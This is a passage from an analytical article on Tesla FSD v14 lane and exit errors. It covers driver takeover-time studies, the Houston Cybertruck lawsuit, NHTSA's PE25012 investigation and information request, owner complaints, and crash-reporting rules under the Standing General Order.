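*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how quickly drivers take over from automation. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, so a typical time is a poor guide to safety. A driver who takes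 2.72 seconds would catch the 2-degree drift with about a second to spare but would already be off the pavement in the 5-degree case.

These times are measured from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. Lambert's car gave no such alert. Researchers call an error without an alert a silent failure, although Lambert's turn signal did give an attentive driver a clue.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied steering errors of this kind in a simulator. Participants supervised an automated car on a bend. At some point the computer added a constant error to the car's turning rate, so that it drifted towards the edge of the road, and they pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take control. On average, the result followed a simple line:

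time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

Both times are in seconds, and the time available is how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. If the same line applied on a highway, drivers would take over 2.1 seconds into the 2-degree drift, with 1.7 seconds left. In the 5-degree case, they would take over after 0.9 seconds, with one second left, which is enough to stop the sideways movement only if they steer quickly and accurately.

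When participants also had to listen for certain letters, they took over with about 0.1 seconds less left before reaching the edge and turned the wheel about 12 per cent less. Reactions varied more between one person's trials than between people, so a driver's good reaction on one drive is weak evidence of how they will react on the next.

Drivers probably did better in the simulator than they would on the road, because every 15-second trial contained a steering error, although some were negligible, and participants were waiting for it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a track and concluded that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering. Even for their two drivers, who were young, experienced and fully briefed, this would use up almost all of the 1.9 seconds available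 in the 5-degree case.

Li and colleagues based their tests on real crashes. In one crash, in October 2022, a Level 2 car following a navigation route took a curved exit ramp without slowing. The system then switched itself off without warning, and the driver reacted only just before the car hit the guardrail.

### Four seconds in Houston

A lawsuit in Texas also depends partly on how much a driver can do in a few seconds. On 18 August 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck pickup hit a concrete barrier at the edge of an overpass on Houston's Eastex Freeway, where the road forks in a Y. The driver, Justine Saint Amour, was injured, but her one-year-old child in the back was unharmed.

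Saint Amour is seeking more than $1 million from Tesla in a suit that Martínez (2026) reported on 23 February in *Tesla Sued After Self-Driving Cybertruck Crashes Into Barrier*. The petition says the truck should have followed the curve to the right but drove straight on, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck owner sues over FSD crash, alleges ‘negligent’ retention of Musk* (2026). Saint Amour disengaged the system and grabbed the wheel too late. The petition calls the system "autopilot", although she had bought the truck with FSD. It also claims that Tesla's cars lack a backup that can override the software when it fails, according to KPRC's *Houston driver sues Tesla after Cybertruck on Autopilot crashes into overpass* (2026).

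Her lawyers released a dashcam video. In it, according to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* (2026), the truck approaches at what looks like highway speed, drives through a row of traffic cones and hits the barrier. Elon Musk responded on X on 18 March 2026 that the logs show the driver "disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing". Tesla will probably have to prove this in court, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati (2026). Saint Amour's lawyer agrees that she disengaged the system before the impact, but says it was already too late to avoid the crash. Lambert also argues that four seconds was too little time for most drivers.

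Full braking on a dry road slows a vehicle by about 25 km/h every second, or 100 km/h in four seconds. If Musk's figure is right, a driver who braked fully at the moment of disengagement would have almost stopped by the time the truck reached the barrier. If the truck also hit the barrier at near highway speed, Saint Amour cannot have braked hard for most of that time. She may have been trying to steer, or still working out what was happening.

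None of this establishes whether FSD would have taken the curve. Lambert infers from the truck's speed that the software had missed it, and reports that FSD has taken turns too fast for him at least half a dozen times. His inference is plausible, but the video cannot show what the software would have done, because a human drove the last four seconds, which is 111 metres at 100 km/h. FSD's target speed and path before Saint Amour took over would be the useful evidence.

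Tesla has blamed Saint Amour's lack of care and asked for a jury trial. If the case goes to trial, both sides' experts may have to explain the logs in public. The Mountain View case was settled before that could happen. A driver's account can also conflict with the logs. After a fatal crash in Texas in 2026, the driver told police that the car was on Autopilot, but the NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Global News, *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says*, 2026).

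### Other drives with version 14

Many drivers have had better experiences on highways. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving attempts 150-mile stress test* (2026) describes a drive on the Pennsylvania Turnpike with v14.3.3. When the car was overtaking and arrows on the road marked the end of its lane, it gave up the pass and pulled in behind the slower vehicle. In a tunnel with double lines, it stayed in its lane, as the signs required, although the writer had expected it to move back to the right. It also made room for a truck that was drifting towards it.

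The writer had to intervene only when parking. The car failed to back into a charging space, and at the destination it circled the car park four times. The car's response to the arrows is good evidence that FSD can act on road markings, since it changed its behaviour at the right place. Its behaviour in the tunnel is weaker evidence, because a car with no reason to change lanes would behave the same way.

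In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026), Arthur Hasler, a retired NASA scientist, reports almost no safety-related interventions in three months of driving, mostly in rural Wisconsin. He also reports that v14.3.7 drove straight on from a right-turn lane marked with an arrow in Iron Mountain, Michigan. Hasler suspects that the map did not include the turn lane. That could explain why the car chose the lane, but the arrow was on the pavement in front of it.

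Other reports of version 14 are harder to weigh. RivianTrackr's *Tesla FSD V14 From a Rivian Owner’s Perspective* quotes a Rivian owner who rented a Tesla for a day, drove over 100 miles with FSD and found it "confident, predictable, and shockingly human". Aregay (2025), in *Tesla Owners Say The New “Sentient” FSD V14 Feels Like a Major Step Backward*, quotes two owners whose cars swerved around skid marks on the interstate, one at more than 70 mph. If the owners are right about the reason, the cars mistook the marks for objects. Neither had data to confirm this, and both were using an early build from October 2025.

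Lambert described a similar incident in Electrek's *Tesla FSD Beta tried to kill me last night* (2023). In 2023, FSD Beta v11.4.7 veered left at 118 km/h on the way to Montreal. He tried again moments later, and the car did the same thing at an opening in the median where emergency vehicles make U-turns. The software has changed too much since then to assume that this incident and the one at exit 217 have the same cause. The second attempt in 2023 was still useful because it connected the swerve to a feature of the road. Lambert's account of exit 217 includes no such repeat.

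### What one failure can establish

The incident shows that v14.3.6 could turn too late for an exit on a clear road, even with the newest hardware, but not how often this happens or whether something about exit 217 caused it. Repeated drives past the exit with the same software and route would help, but even after 20 drives without a swerve, a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent would remain plausible.

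Reports of successful drives have the same weakness. In *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), Tesla celebrates David Moss, an owner who drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without an intervention, as part of a streak of over 12,000 miles. Lambert has put the distance between critical interventions at a couple of thousand miles, without naming the data behind that figure.

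The two are compatible. If critical failures happened at random, on average once every 2,000 miles, the chance of a 2,700-mile drive without one would be e^(−2,700/2,000), or 26 per cent. For 12,000 miles it would be 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. If 100,000 owners each drove that far, about 250 would have a streak like Moss's, and Tesla could choose which of them to write about. Journalists and owners are also more likely to post a frightening drive than a dull one. Estimating the real rate would require counting all failures and all miles driven.

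### Rare failures and attention

Two and a half months before the incident at exit 217, Lambert wrote in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent* (2026) that he was paying less attention than before. He had tested every version of Autopilot and FSD and often travelled hundreds of miles without intervening.

Psychologists call the gradual loss of attention during monitoring the vigilance decrement. At highway speed, 2,000 miles is 30 to 40 hours of driving in which nothing requires the driver to act. A system that fails every few minutes keeps drivers alert, but FSD now fails rarely enough that their attention can lapse, and often enough that it still needs them.

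Better software may not make supervised driving safer by the same amount if drivers pay less attention as it improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that FSD fails critically once in 2,000 miles and that its driver is inattentive 10 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, a failure coincides with inattention once in 20,000 miles. If the software becomes five times better but the driver is now inattentive half the time, the figure is still once in 20,000 miles. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to replace these numbers with real ones. As Lambert notes, drivers intervene less often when the software improves, but also when they stop paying attention, and Tesla publishes nothing that would distinguish the two causes. Almost all of its driver-assistance crash reports to NHTSA also have redacted narratives.

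Expertise gives drivers limited protection against FSD errors. Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, wrecked his Tesla when FSD went off course in a turn and he could not recover in time. Jonathan Challinger's Cybertruck hit a light post while he was not looking, by his own account in Fortune (2025).

Lambert, citing research, writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation hands back control. That is much longer than the takeover times above, but it measures something different, since a driver can grab the wheel in a second or two and still need longer to understand the situation. At exit 217, grabbing the wheel was enough because the road was empty. If a car had been alongside, Lambert would also have needed to know where it was before he steered back.

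Tesla's cabin camera is supposed to keep drivers attentive. In a test of v14.3.3 in May 2026, the Teslarati writer scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds in FSD's Standard mode without a warning, long enough to travel more than two kilometres at 110 km/h. In the faster Hurry mode, the car warned the writer after about 31 seconds of using its screen. Tesla may have tightened the monitoring before v14.3.6, but even 31 seconds is many times longer than any of the swerves in the table.

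Earlier notice of what the car is about to do could help more than a faster warning about phone use. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers responded better to silent failures when the car projected its planned path onto the windscreen. If Lambert's car had displayed a path into the ditch one second before it began to turn, he would have had roughly 50% more time to react to a 5-degree swerve. This would only work if the software planned the turn a second ahead and the driver was looking at the display.

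## The US investigation into FSD's response to lane markings

Nobody outside Tesla can tell why Lambert's car turned at exit 217. For similar errors on American roads, NHTSA can order Tesla to hand over the car's logs. On 7 October 2025, the agency opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars running FSD. Most of the reported errors happened at ordinary junctions, but NHTSA's questions to Tesla could apply equally to errors at highway exits.

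### The reports behind the investigation

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The investigation covers every Tesla that has had FSD (Supervised) or FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles.

Owners submitted 44 of the reports as complaints. The other 14 came from the press and from the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Only three of the complaints involved a crash, so NHTSA learned of most of the crashes from Tesla's mandatory reports.

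The agency described three main kinds of error:

| What FSD did, according to the reports | Owner complaints | Crash reports | Media reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove through a red light, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Entered opposing lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

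NHTSA warns that some complaints describe more than one error, so a report can appear in more than one row of the table. The last column adds up to 58, the total number of reports, only by coincidence. The table includes 12 crash reports, although the agency lists 11, and 42 complaints, although it received 44. Allowing for overlap, between 24 and 33 of the 58 reports concern lanes.

The second row combines two kinds of error that may have little in common, and NHTSA does not count them separately. A double yellow line separates opposing traffic on US roads, and a car that crosses one while driving straight has usually had the line in view for some time. A car turning left has to find its new lane across a junction that may have no lane markings.

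Four of the 11 turn-lane reports are crash reports, compared with two of the 22 about opposing lanes. Turning from the wrong lane may be more likely to cause a collision because there is often a car alongside. Drivers may also rarely complain about a turn-lane error unless they crash, whereas a swerve towards oncoming traffic frightens them enough to report it. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

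These figures amount to one report for every 50,000 cars. None of them is a failure rate, because some of those cars have hardly been driven with FSD and most drivers who correct a wrong turn do not report it to the government.

Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to fix it there. NHTSA doesn't describe the fix, so the cause could have been a wrong map entry, an unusual arrangement of signals or something else about the junction. The agency reports no similar cluster of lane errors.

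### How a supervised error can be a defect

NHTSA accepts that FSD is a Level 2 system and that its driver remains fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law. The agency still asks whether some of FSD's actions are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision."

The argument is that a driver can supervise FSD only with enough time to notice, understand and correct a wrong manoeuvre. If FSD abruptly crosses a double yellow line with no signal and nothing on the screen, even an attentive driver may not react in time. Holding that driver responsible determines who pays the fine but does not make the car safer. If FSD signals a wrong turn several seconds ahead, the driver has a fair chance of preventing it.

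NHTSA's review covers how FSD detects and responds to lane markings and wrong-way signs, what warnings drivers receive, and how much time they have to respond. The agency has not specified a minimum number of seconds. The studies of takeover times found that reactions vary so much that any minimum would be too short for some attentive drivers.

Tesla has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to a news story republished by FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group. Regulators reply that many drivers in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. Tesla is referring to a general warning that errors will happen at some point, whereas these drivers reported getting no alert that an error was happening. A general warning justifies expecting drivers to watch the road, but it doesn't give them more time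 to react to an error.

US case law also makes it harder to blame the driver for every error. In 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. Tesla could still argue that an error a driver easily corrects is not a failure of the car, or that 58 reports are not a significant number. The second argument depends on how many errors went unreported.

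### Thirty seconds before the violation

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 11 questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The letter defines the alleged defect more broadly than the document that opened the investigation. The definition includes any response to signals, signs or lane markings that may be a traffic violation, and any failure to give the driver adequate notice of what the car is about to do. It also covers "improper lane use" outside junctions, so driving across a gore area would probably qualify.

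For each crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. At 110 km/h a car covers 917 metres in that time, enough to include the whole approach to an exit. The timeline should contain, among other things:

| What NHTSA wants to know | What the answer would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Which signals, signs, lane lines and arrows the software perceived, and whether it was right | Whether there was a perception error |
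| Whether this conflicted with the map data | Whether the map was wrong, or the software ignored a correct map |
| The planned movement and target lane | Whether there was a planning error |
| What the screen displayed, when the turn signal came on and which alerts sounded | Whether the driver had notice |
| How the software rated the driver's attention, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated | Whether the driver was watching, and how quickly they reacted |

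Suppose a car in a left-turn-only lane drives straight and hits another car. If the software took the arrow for a straight one while the map had the lane as turn-only, it misread the camera images and gave the map too little weight. If it read the arrow correctly but the map had the lane as a through lane, the error was probably in the map. If both were right and the software still planned to go straight, perhaps because the route continued that way, the error was in planning. If it planned a left turn that the car did not make, the error was in control.

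When the screen showed the driver the car's planned path matters just as much. A screen that displayed a left turn until the car went straight would have misled an attentive driver. The driver had a chance to intervene if the straight path appeared five seconds ahead.

This is far more information than anyone had about Mountain View or exit 217. For every report, with or without a crash, NHTSA also asked for the software version, the version of the map data at that location, and any logs, videos and recordings of the car's screen, but it did not ask for a timeline of near misses. If Lambert's swerve had happened in the United States and he had complained, NHTSA could have received the raw data, but Tesla would not have had to explain it.

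The request also fits older software better than current FSD. It is written as if the software first classifies lane markings and then plans a response, but an end-to-end network does not do these in separate steps. NHTSA partly allows for this by asking how FSD works, how it uses maps and sensors, and how it handles conflicts between them.

NHTSA asked Tesla for all tests and simulations related to the alleged defect, including planned ones. It did not ask Tesla to replay any incident with a corrected map or clearer paint, but if Tesla had done so for its own purposes, its response should include those replays.

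Tesla also had to give NHTSA the miles driven each month with FSD engaged and its own count of complaints, field reports, crashes and lawsuits. NHTSA could use these to calculate the number of reported violations per million miles. That rate would miss unreported errors, but it could show whether a new software version made violations more or less frequent.

NHTSA also asked for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Tesla has an interest in answering yes, but the agency could check that answer against the timestamps of the car's first wrong movement, the driver's first response and the impact.

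### Owner complaints as evidence

Americans who think a car has a safety defect can report it on NHTSA's website or by calling its hotline. They give the model, the date and the part that seems to have failed, and describe what happened. NHTSA removes personal details and publishes the complaint without first checking whether it is true.

In a letter to a Tesla owner, NHTSA (2025) explained that it continuously monitors complaints for possible defect trends. A single complaint therefore means little by itself, but it matters more when others describe the same error or when the agency uses the identification number to request the vehicle's logs.

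Some complaints describe errors at ramps and turn lanes in detail. The following are allegations by owners, and NHTSA has not confirmed them.

Complaint 11690899, in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), concerns a crash on 27 September 2025. The owner writes that the car was in the middle lane of a surface street when FSD suddenly turned right onto a freeway on-ramp, too fast and without steering enough, and the car hit the barrier on the left. The driver reported whiplash and pain in the shoulder and chest, and said there had been no alert.

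The car hit the left-hand barrier while turning right, so it ran wide, which fits the owner's account of the speed. It may have selected the ramp too late, as at exit 217, or it may have planned the turn in time and misjudged the bend. No police officer came to the scene, and no dealer had reproduced the problem. But the owner had kept the dashcam video and asked Tesla to preserve the logs, so an investigator could check the account.

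In complaint 11720843, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2026), the owner reports that FSD drove straight on from a left-turn-only lane in Las Vegas on 14 February 2026. The weather was clear and the arrows were visible. The car collided with another vehicle going straight, injuring two people. The owner estimates having had less than a second to react. The police put the driver at fault.

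The police were deciding who broke the traffic rules, so that finding does not settle NHTSA's question of whether supervision was possible. The complaint leaves out how the car got into the turn lane and where the route was supposed to go. If FSD chose the lane, its first mistake happened well before the junction, and the driver had more than a second to notice that something was wrong. If the driver chose the lane and then switched FSD on, there may have been no earlier sign of a problem.

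*NHTSA Complaint #11718949*, from the third owner, describes a crash on a California highway on 28 January 2026 but doesn't mention an exit or ramp. FSD allegedly disengaged about one second before the car steered into a concrete divider. The owner had saved the video and the report from the event data recorder, a device that stores a car's speed, steering and braking around a crash.

The recorder may well confirm that one second, but that wouldn't establish why FSD disengaged. FSD disengages when it can't continue, and also when a driver turns the wheel firmly. The record would look similar if the driver grabbed the wheel because the car was already heading for the divider, or steered into the divider by mistake. The force on the steering wheel and FSD's planned path just before it disengaged would help distinguish these cases. The same problem applies to the four seconds in Houston.

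None of the three complaints is among the 62 that NHTSA attached to its December letter. Two date from 2026, after the letter was sent. The on-ramp complaint was in the system five days before the investigation opened, and NHTSA does not explain its absence. The owner filed it under lane departure and collision avoidance and did not mention a sign or lane marking in the description, so NHTSA may have missed it in its search. Other relevant complaints may be missing for the same reason.

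Publicity can also inflate the number of complaints. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists the original 44 complaints, so the December list added 18. Complaint numbers roughly follow the order of filing, and 17 of the 18 have higher numbers than the on-ramp complaint, filed on 2 October, which suggests they were filed later. News of the investigation probably prompted some owners to file complaints, including about older incidents.

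The total, including crash reports and news stories, rose from 58 to 80 in two months, an increase of 38 per cent. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) incorrectly gives the increase as 60 per cent. The rise cannot show that FSD was getting worse, because more cars may have been using it and more owners knew where to complain.

### The recall of 2023

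NHTSA had raised one of these errors with Tesla before. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta (recall 23V-085) because the software could drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. It could also roll through stop signs, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution, and respond poorly to changes in the speed limit.

Tesla wrote in its recall report that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out the recall as a precaution. It knew of 18 possibly related warranty claims and of no injuries or deaths. The remedy was a free over-the-air software update.

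Less than three years later, NHTSA had 11 reports of turn-lane errors. Some of these errors could predate the update, because the investigation includes FSD Beta and the opening document does not give dates or software versions for them. The reports therefore do not establish that the remedy failed. Tesla also switched to an end-to-end network in 2024. A rule that kept the old software out of turn-only lanes would have disappeared with the old code, and the new network would have had to learn the same behaviour from examples, so the same error in 2022 and 2025 may have different causes.

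NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change related to the alleged defect since the start of production, including the reason for it and its expected effect on safety. For each change, Tesla had to state whether it planned a recall and, if not, why the law did not require one. The answer matters because Tesla updates its software every few weeks, and an ordinary update can remove an error without anyone outside the company learning that it existed, whereas a recall requires the manufacturer to describe the defect publicly and notify owners.

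### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for five more weeks to answer every question except the first, which was about production figures. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said that the response period included the Christmas holidays and that it was also answering two other large requests from the agency.

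Tesla had also searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and 8,313 records still needed manual review. At about 300 a day, this would take 28 working days, consistent with Tesla's expected finish date in February. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about each incident at a rate of ten incidents a week. At that pace, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks, and any others Tesla found in its own files would add to that time.

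The slow pace is plausible if engineers have to reconstruct each case from video and logs. It suggests that few FSD errors will ever get a proper diagnosis. The keyword search also misses any error that nobody described in words.

Three more extensions followed:

| Granted | Material | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Vehicle data and video for each incident | 9 March |
| 4 March | Tests, analyses and software changes | 13 April |
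| 20 March | Crash timelines and assessments | In stages from 27 March to 17 April |

Lambert argues that a company that claims billions of miles of FSD data should not need months to retrieve video of known incidents. That criticism seems fair for the reports NHTSA had already identified, but less fair for the thousands of records Tesla had to read first. Tesla met the agency twice in early February, and the published notes of both meetings are fully redacted.

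Missing a deadline without permission can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's letter. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that cap, so the daily penalty is a modest threat to a company of Tesla's size unless the agency counts many violations at once.

Two of the extensions also narrowed the information NHTSA would receive. According to the NHTSA memo of 4 March, NHTSA and Tesla agreed that the information on Tesla's tests and software changes would cover only FSD (Supervised). This presumably excludes the changes Tesla made to FSD Beta for the 2023 recall, which offered the best chance of learning whether turn-lane errors persisted after the remedy or returned later.

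The NHTSA memo of 20 March refers to "agreed upon data" for the crash timelines, and to a written narrative for incidents where such data do not exist. It does not list the agreed data. If they include the perceived markings, the map and the planned path, NHTSA can separate the causes much as it intended in its letter. A narrative written by Tesla months after a crash would be much weaker evidence.

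The public may never see most of this material. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered marked parts of its answers in an earlier investigation. Tesla must also supply a redacted version, but it is most likely to black out the parts about the software's perception and planning.

### From preliminary evaluation to recall

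PE stands for preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA collects reports, questions the manufacturer, and then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis. In this second stage, the agency examines the suspected defect more closely, often with its own tests. Carrier Management (2026) describes this second stage as the one that typically precedes a potential recall.

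If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it asks the manufacturer for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses can argue its case at a public meeting, after which the agency can order the recall and the company can challenge the order in court. This rarely happens, since most manufacturers recall their vehicles voluntarily earlier in the process, as Tesla did in 2023.

NHTSA can also close a case without settling whether a defect exists. In April 2026 it closed its preliminary evaluation of Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a car without anyone in the driver's seat, after Tesla had sent out six software updates. The agency cited the low number and severity of incidents. Electrek reported that the agency also said closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. If PE25012 ended the same way, the cause of the lane errors would remain unresolved.

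The status of PE25012 in December 2026 is uncertain. Electrek described it as active in March, and Tesla's last known deadline passed on 17 April. Since then there has been no clear sign of an upgrade, a closure or a recall, and no public finding about why FSD crossed the lines. Eight months without apparent news would not be unusual, since NHTSA took 17 months to upgrade its investigation of FSD in reduced visibility. At that pace, a decision on PE25012 would come in March 2027.

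## Fatal road departures in 2026 and what crash reports leave out

Most of the crashes in NHTSA's FSD investigation came to light through reports that Tesla has to file. Often these reports are also the only public sign that a car in a fatal crash had driver assistance switched on. By October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* listed nine reports that the site had matched to deaths the local press had covered as ordinary accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

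In four of the nine crashes, the car ran off the road. Three of these happened in Vineland, New Jersey, near Pattonsburg, Missouri, and in Vinemont, Alabama. In September and October 2026, Electrek linked all three to driver assistance, but only the Vineland crash happened that year.

### Three cars that left the road

On the morning of 22 August 2026, a 2021 Model Y was travelling south on Route 55 in Vineland. State police reported that its driver lost control and ran off the left side of the road. The car crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into the northbound lanes, where it struck an SUV head-on, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. The police did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing lists the system as "Verified Engaged". The Tesla's driver survived, unlike the drivers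 in the other two crashes, and may be able to describe what happened.

The Pattonsburg crash happened on 14 April 2025. At about 3 p.m., a 2024 Model Y going south on Interstate 35 left the west side of the road and hit a guardrail. The driver, a 64-year-old woman wearing a seat belt, died at the scene. flyingpenguin's *MO Tesla Kills One in “Veered” Crash* reproduces a local news report with the highway patrol's account, which gives no reason for the departure. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* cites Tesla's filing, which says that driver assistance was engaged and the car was going 73 mph in a 70 mph zone. West was to the car's right, where exits usually are, but none of these accounts mentions an exit.

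On the evening of 7 December 2025, another 2021 Model Y left Alabama Highway 157 near Vinemont, hit two trees and caught fire. The 29-year-old driver died, and a passer-by pulled her baby daughter from the car. Tesla's filing lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 55 mph, according to Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*. Tesla entered "unknown" for the type of road and for what the car hit, so the trees appear only in the police account.

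The filings don't include names, so these links depend on Electrek's matching. The site compares the town, month, car model and outcome, converts the filed time to local time, and checks that no other fatal Tesla crash fits. For Pattonsburg, the filed time is 3:03 p.m., which matches the time police gave. For Vinemont, it is 8:09 p.m., which is half an hour after the earliest police estimate but within their range. Electrek had noticed from news reports that the Vineland crash was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. The matches are very probably right, because fatal Tesla crashes are rare enough that two in the same small area in one month would be surprising.

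In all three cases, the public still does not know which system was on, whether it was steering when the car left its lane, what it detected or what the driver was doing. The published accounts do not describe the lane markings either.

A car may leave its lane because the software misreads a line, or because the driver falls ill, swerves around an animal or presses the wrong pedal. In another crash on Electrek's list, a Model 3 in Clute, Texas, left the road at 104 mph with driver assistance verified as engaged. Police suspected a medical episode.

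Electrek calls road departure "the failure mode that shows up more than any other" in Tesla's reports. It bases this on a field for the car's movement before the crash, which records where the car went but not why. Cars that run off a road at speed are also more likely than cars that briefly cross a line to set off an airbag and therefore meet the criteria for a report. Electrek also writes that the system being engaged does not prove that it caused the crash.

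### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to about a hundred named companies. A company must report a crash of a Level 2 car if

- it happened on a public road in the United States;
- the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash; and
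- somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles, or one of them hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.

The company must report a crash even if the driver switched the system off and then drove most of a kilometre by hand at highway speed before impact. The order also treats a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and the car refused. Electrek wrote in its headline about Vinemont that the system was "active in crash", but the filing doesn't establish this unless Tesla uses "engaged" more strictly than the order does.

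The company must report the crash within five calendar days of learning of it. News stories, lawsuits and customer complaints count as notice, even if the company has not verified them. If it later receives materially new information on certain points, such as the injuries or whether the system was on, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had only one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment also narrowed the criteria, so towing alone no longer makes a Level 2 car's crash reportable, although Electrek still lists it.

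NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and left it unchanged. It gave its reasons in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a 26 May notice responding to 14 public comments. The agency kept the 30-second window because control may pass between car and driver shortly before a crash, and drivers may be confused about which is in control. It also plans to turn the order, which otherwise runs until April 2028, into a regulation.

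### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports in a monthly data file. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential, and the agency removes details that could identify people.

| Part of the report | In the public file |
|---|---|
| Model and year of the car, town and state | Yes |
| Date | Month and year only |
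| Identification number | Without the last six digits |
| Speed, movement before the crash, object hit | Yes, if the company filled them in |
| Whether driver assistance was engaged | Yes |
| Injuries | Only the most severe one |
| Name or version of the system | The company may request confidentiality |
| Whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for | The company may request confidentiality |
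| Description of the crash | The company may request confidentiality |

Tesla requests confidentiality for all three fields in nearly every report. In its report on the Pattonsburg crash, it redacted separate entries for the system, hardware and software. The crash happened two months before the current form took effect, which probably explains the extra entries and the missing "Verified" label.

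Because Tesla redacts the version, "engaged" may mean Autopilot or FSD. Both can steer along a highway, so either could have been on in a road departure. Electrek reasonably infers that FSD was on in a crash in Batavia, Illinois, because the car was turning left, which basic Autopilot cannot do at a junction. None of the three road departures involved a manoeuvre that would rule out Autopilot. All three cars were also built before Autopilot ended on new cars, so their age doesn't rule it out either.

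Four fatal crashes in July 2026 killed at least seven people, according to 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. The injury field in each crash report records only one person, so anyone adding up deaths from the four reports would count only four.

### Counting Tesla's reports

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 3,763 Tesla crashes in NHTSA's files, after merging the current file with the archive and keeping only the latest version of each report. Tesla had redacted the description in 99.9 per cent of those reports, leaving about four descriptions that the public can read. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no descriptions in theirs.

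These are Electrek's figures, not official totals, and NHTSA's published estimates allow only a rough check. NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports in a single year from all manufacturers, so the similarity to Electrek's total is a coincidence. Electrek counted 826 Tesla crashes in the first half of 2026. If Tesla still accounts for about 85 per cent of the industry's reports, as it does in the full data, the industry total would be around 1,900 a year, roughly half of NHTSA's estimate. NHTSA allowed for growth and may have counted some crashes more than once, but it is unclear whether this explains the whole gap.

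The 207 crashes in May 2026 were a record at the time. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) then reported 236 for July. Recent months tend to be undercounted at first because reports arrive late. One new data release had added 139 crashes to the May figure, though it still stood at 207 in September, according to 凤凰网.

### Why the counts are not rates

Electrek's crash count rose 74 per cent, from 476 in the first half of 2025 to 826 in the first half of 2026, even though the criteria had narrowed. The crash rate would be unchanged if owners also drove 74 per cent more miles with the systems on, and 13 per cent lower if that mileage doubled. The order does not require companies to report mileage, and Electrek acknowledges that the rate per mile could be falling.

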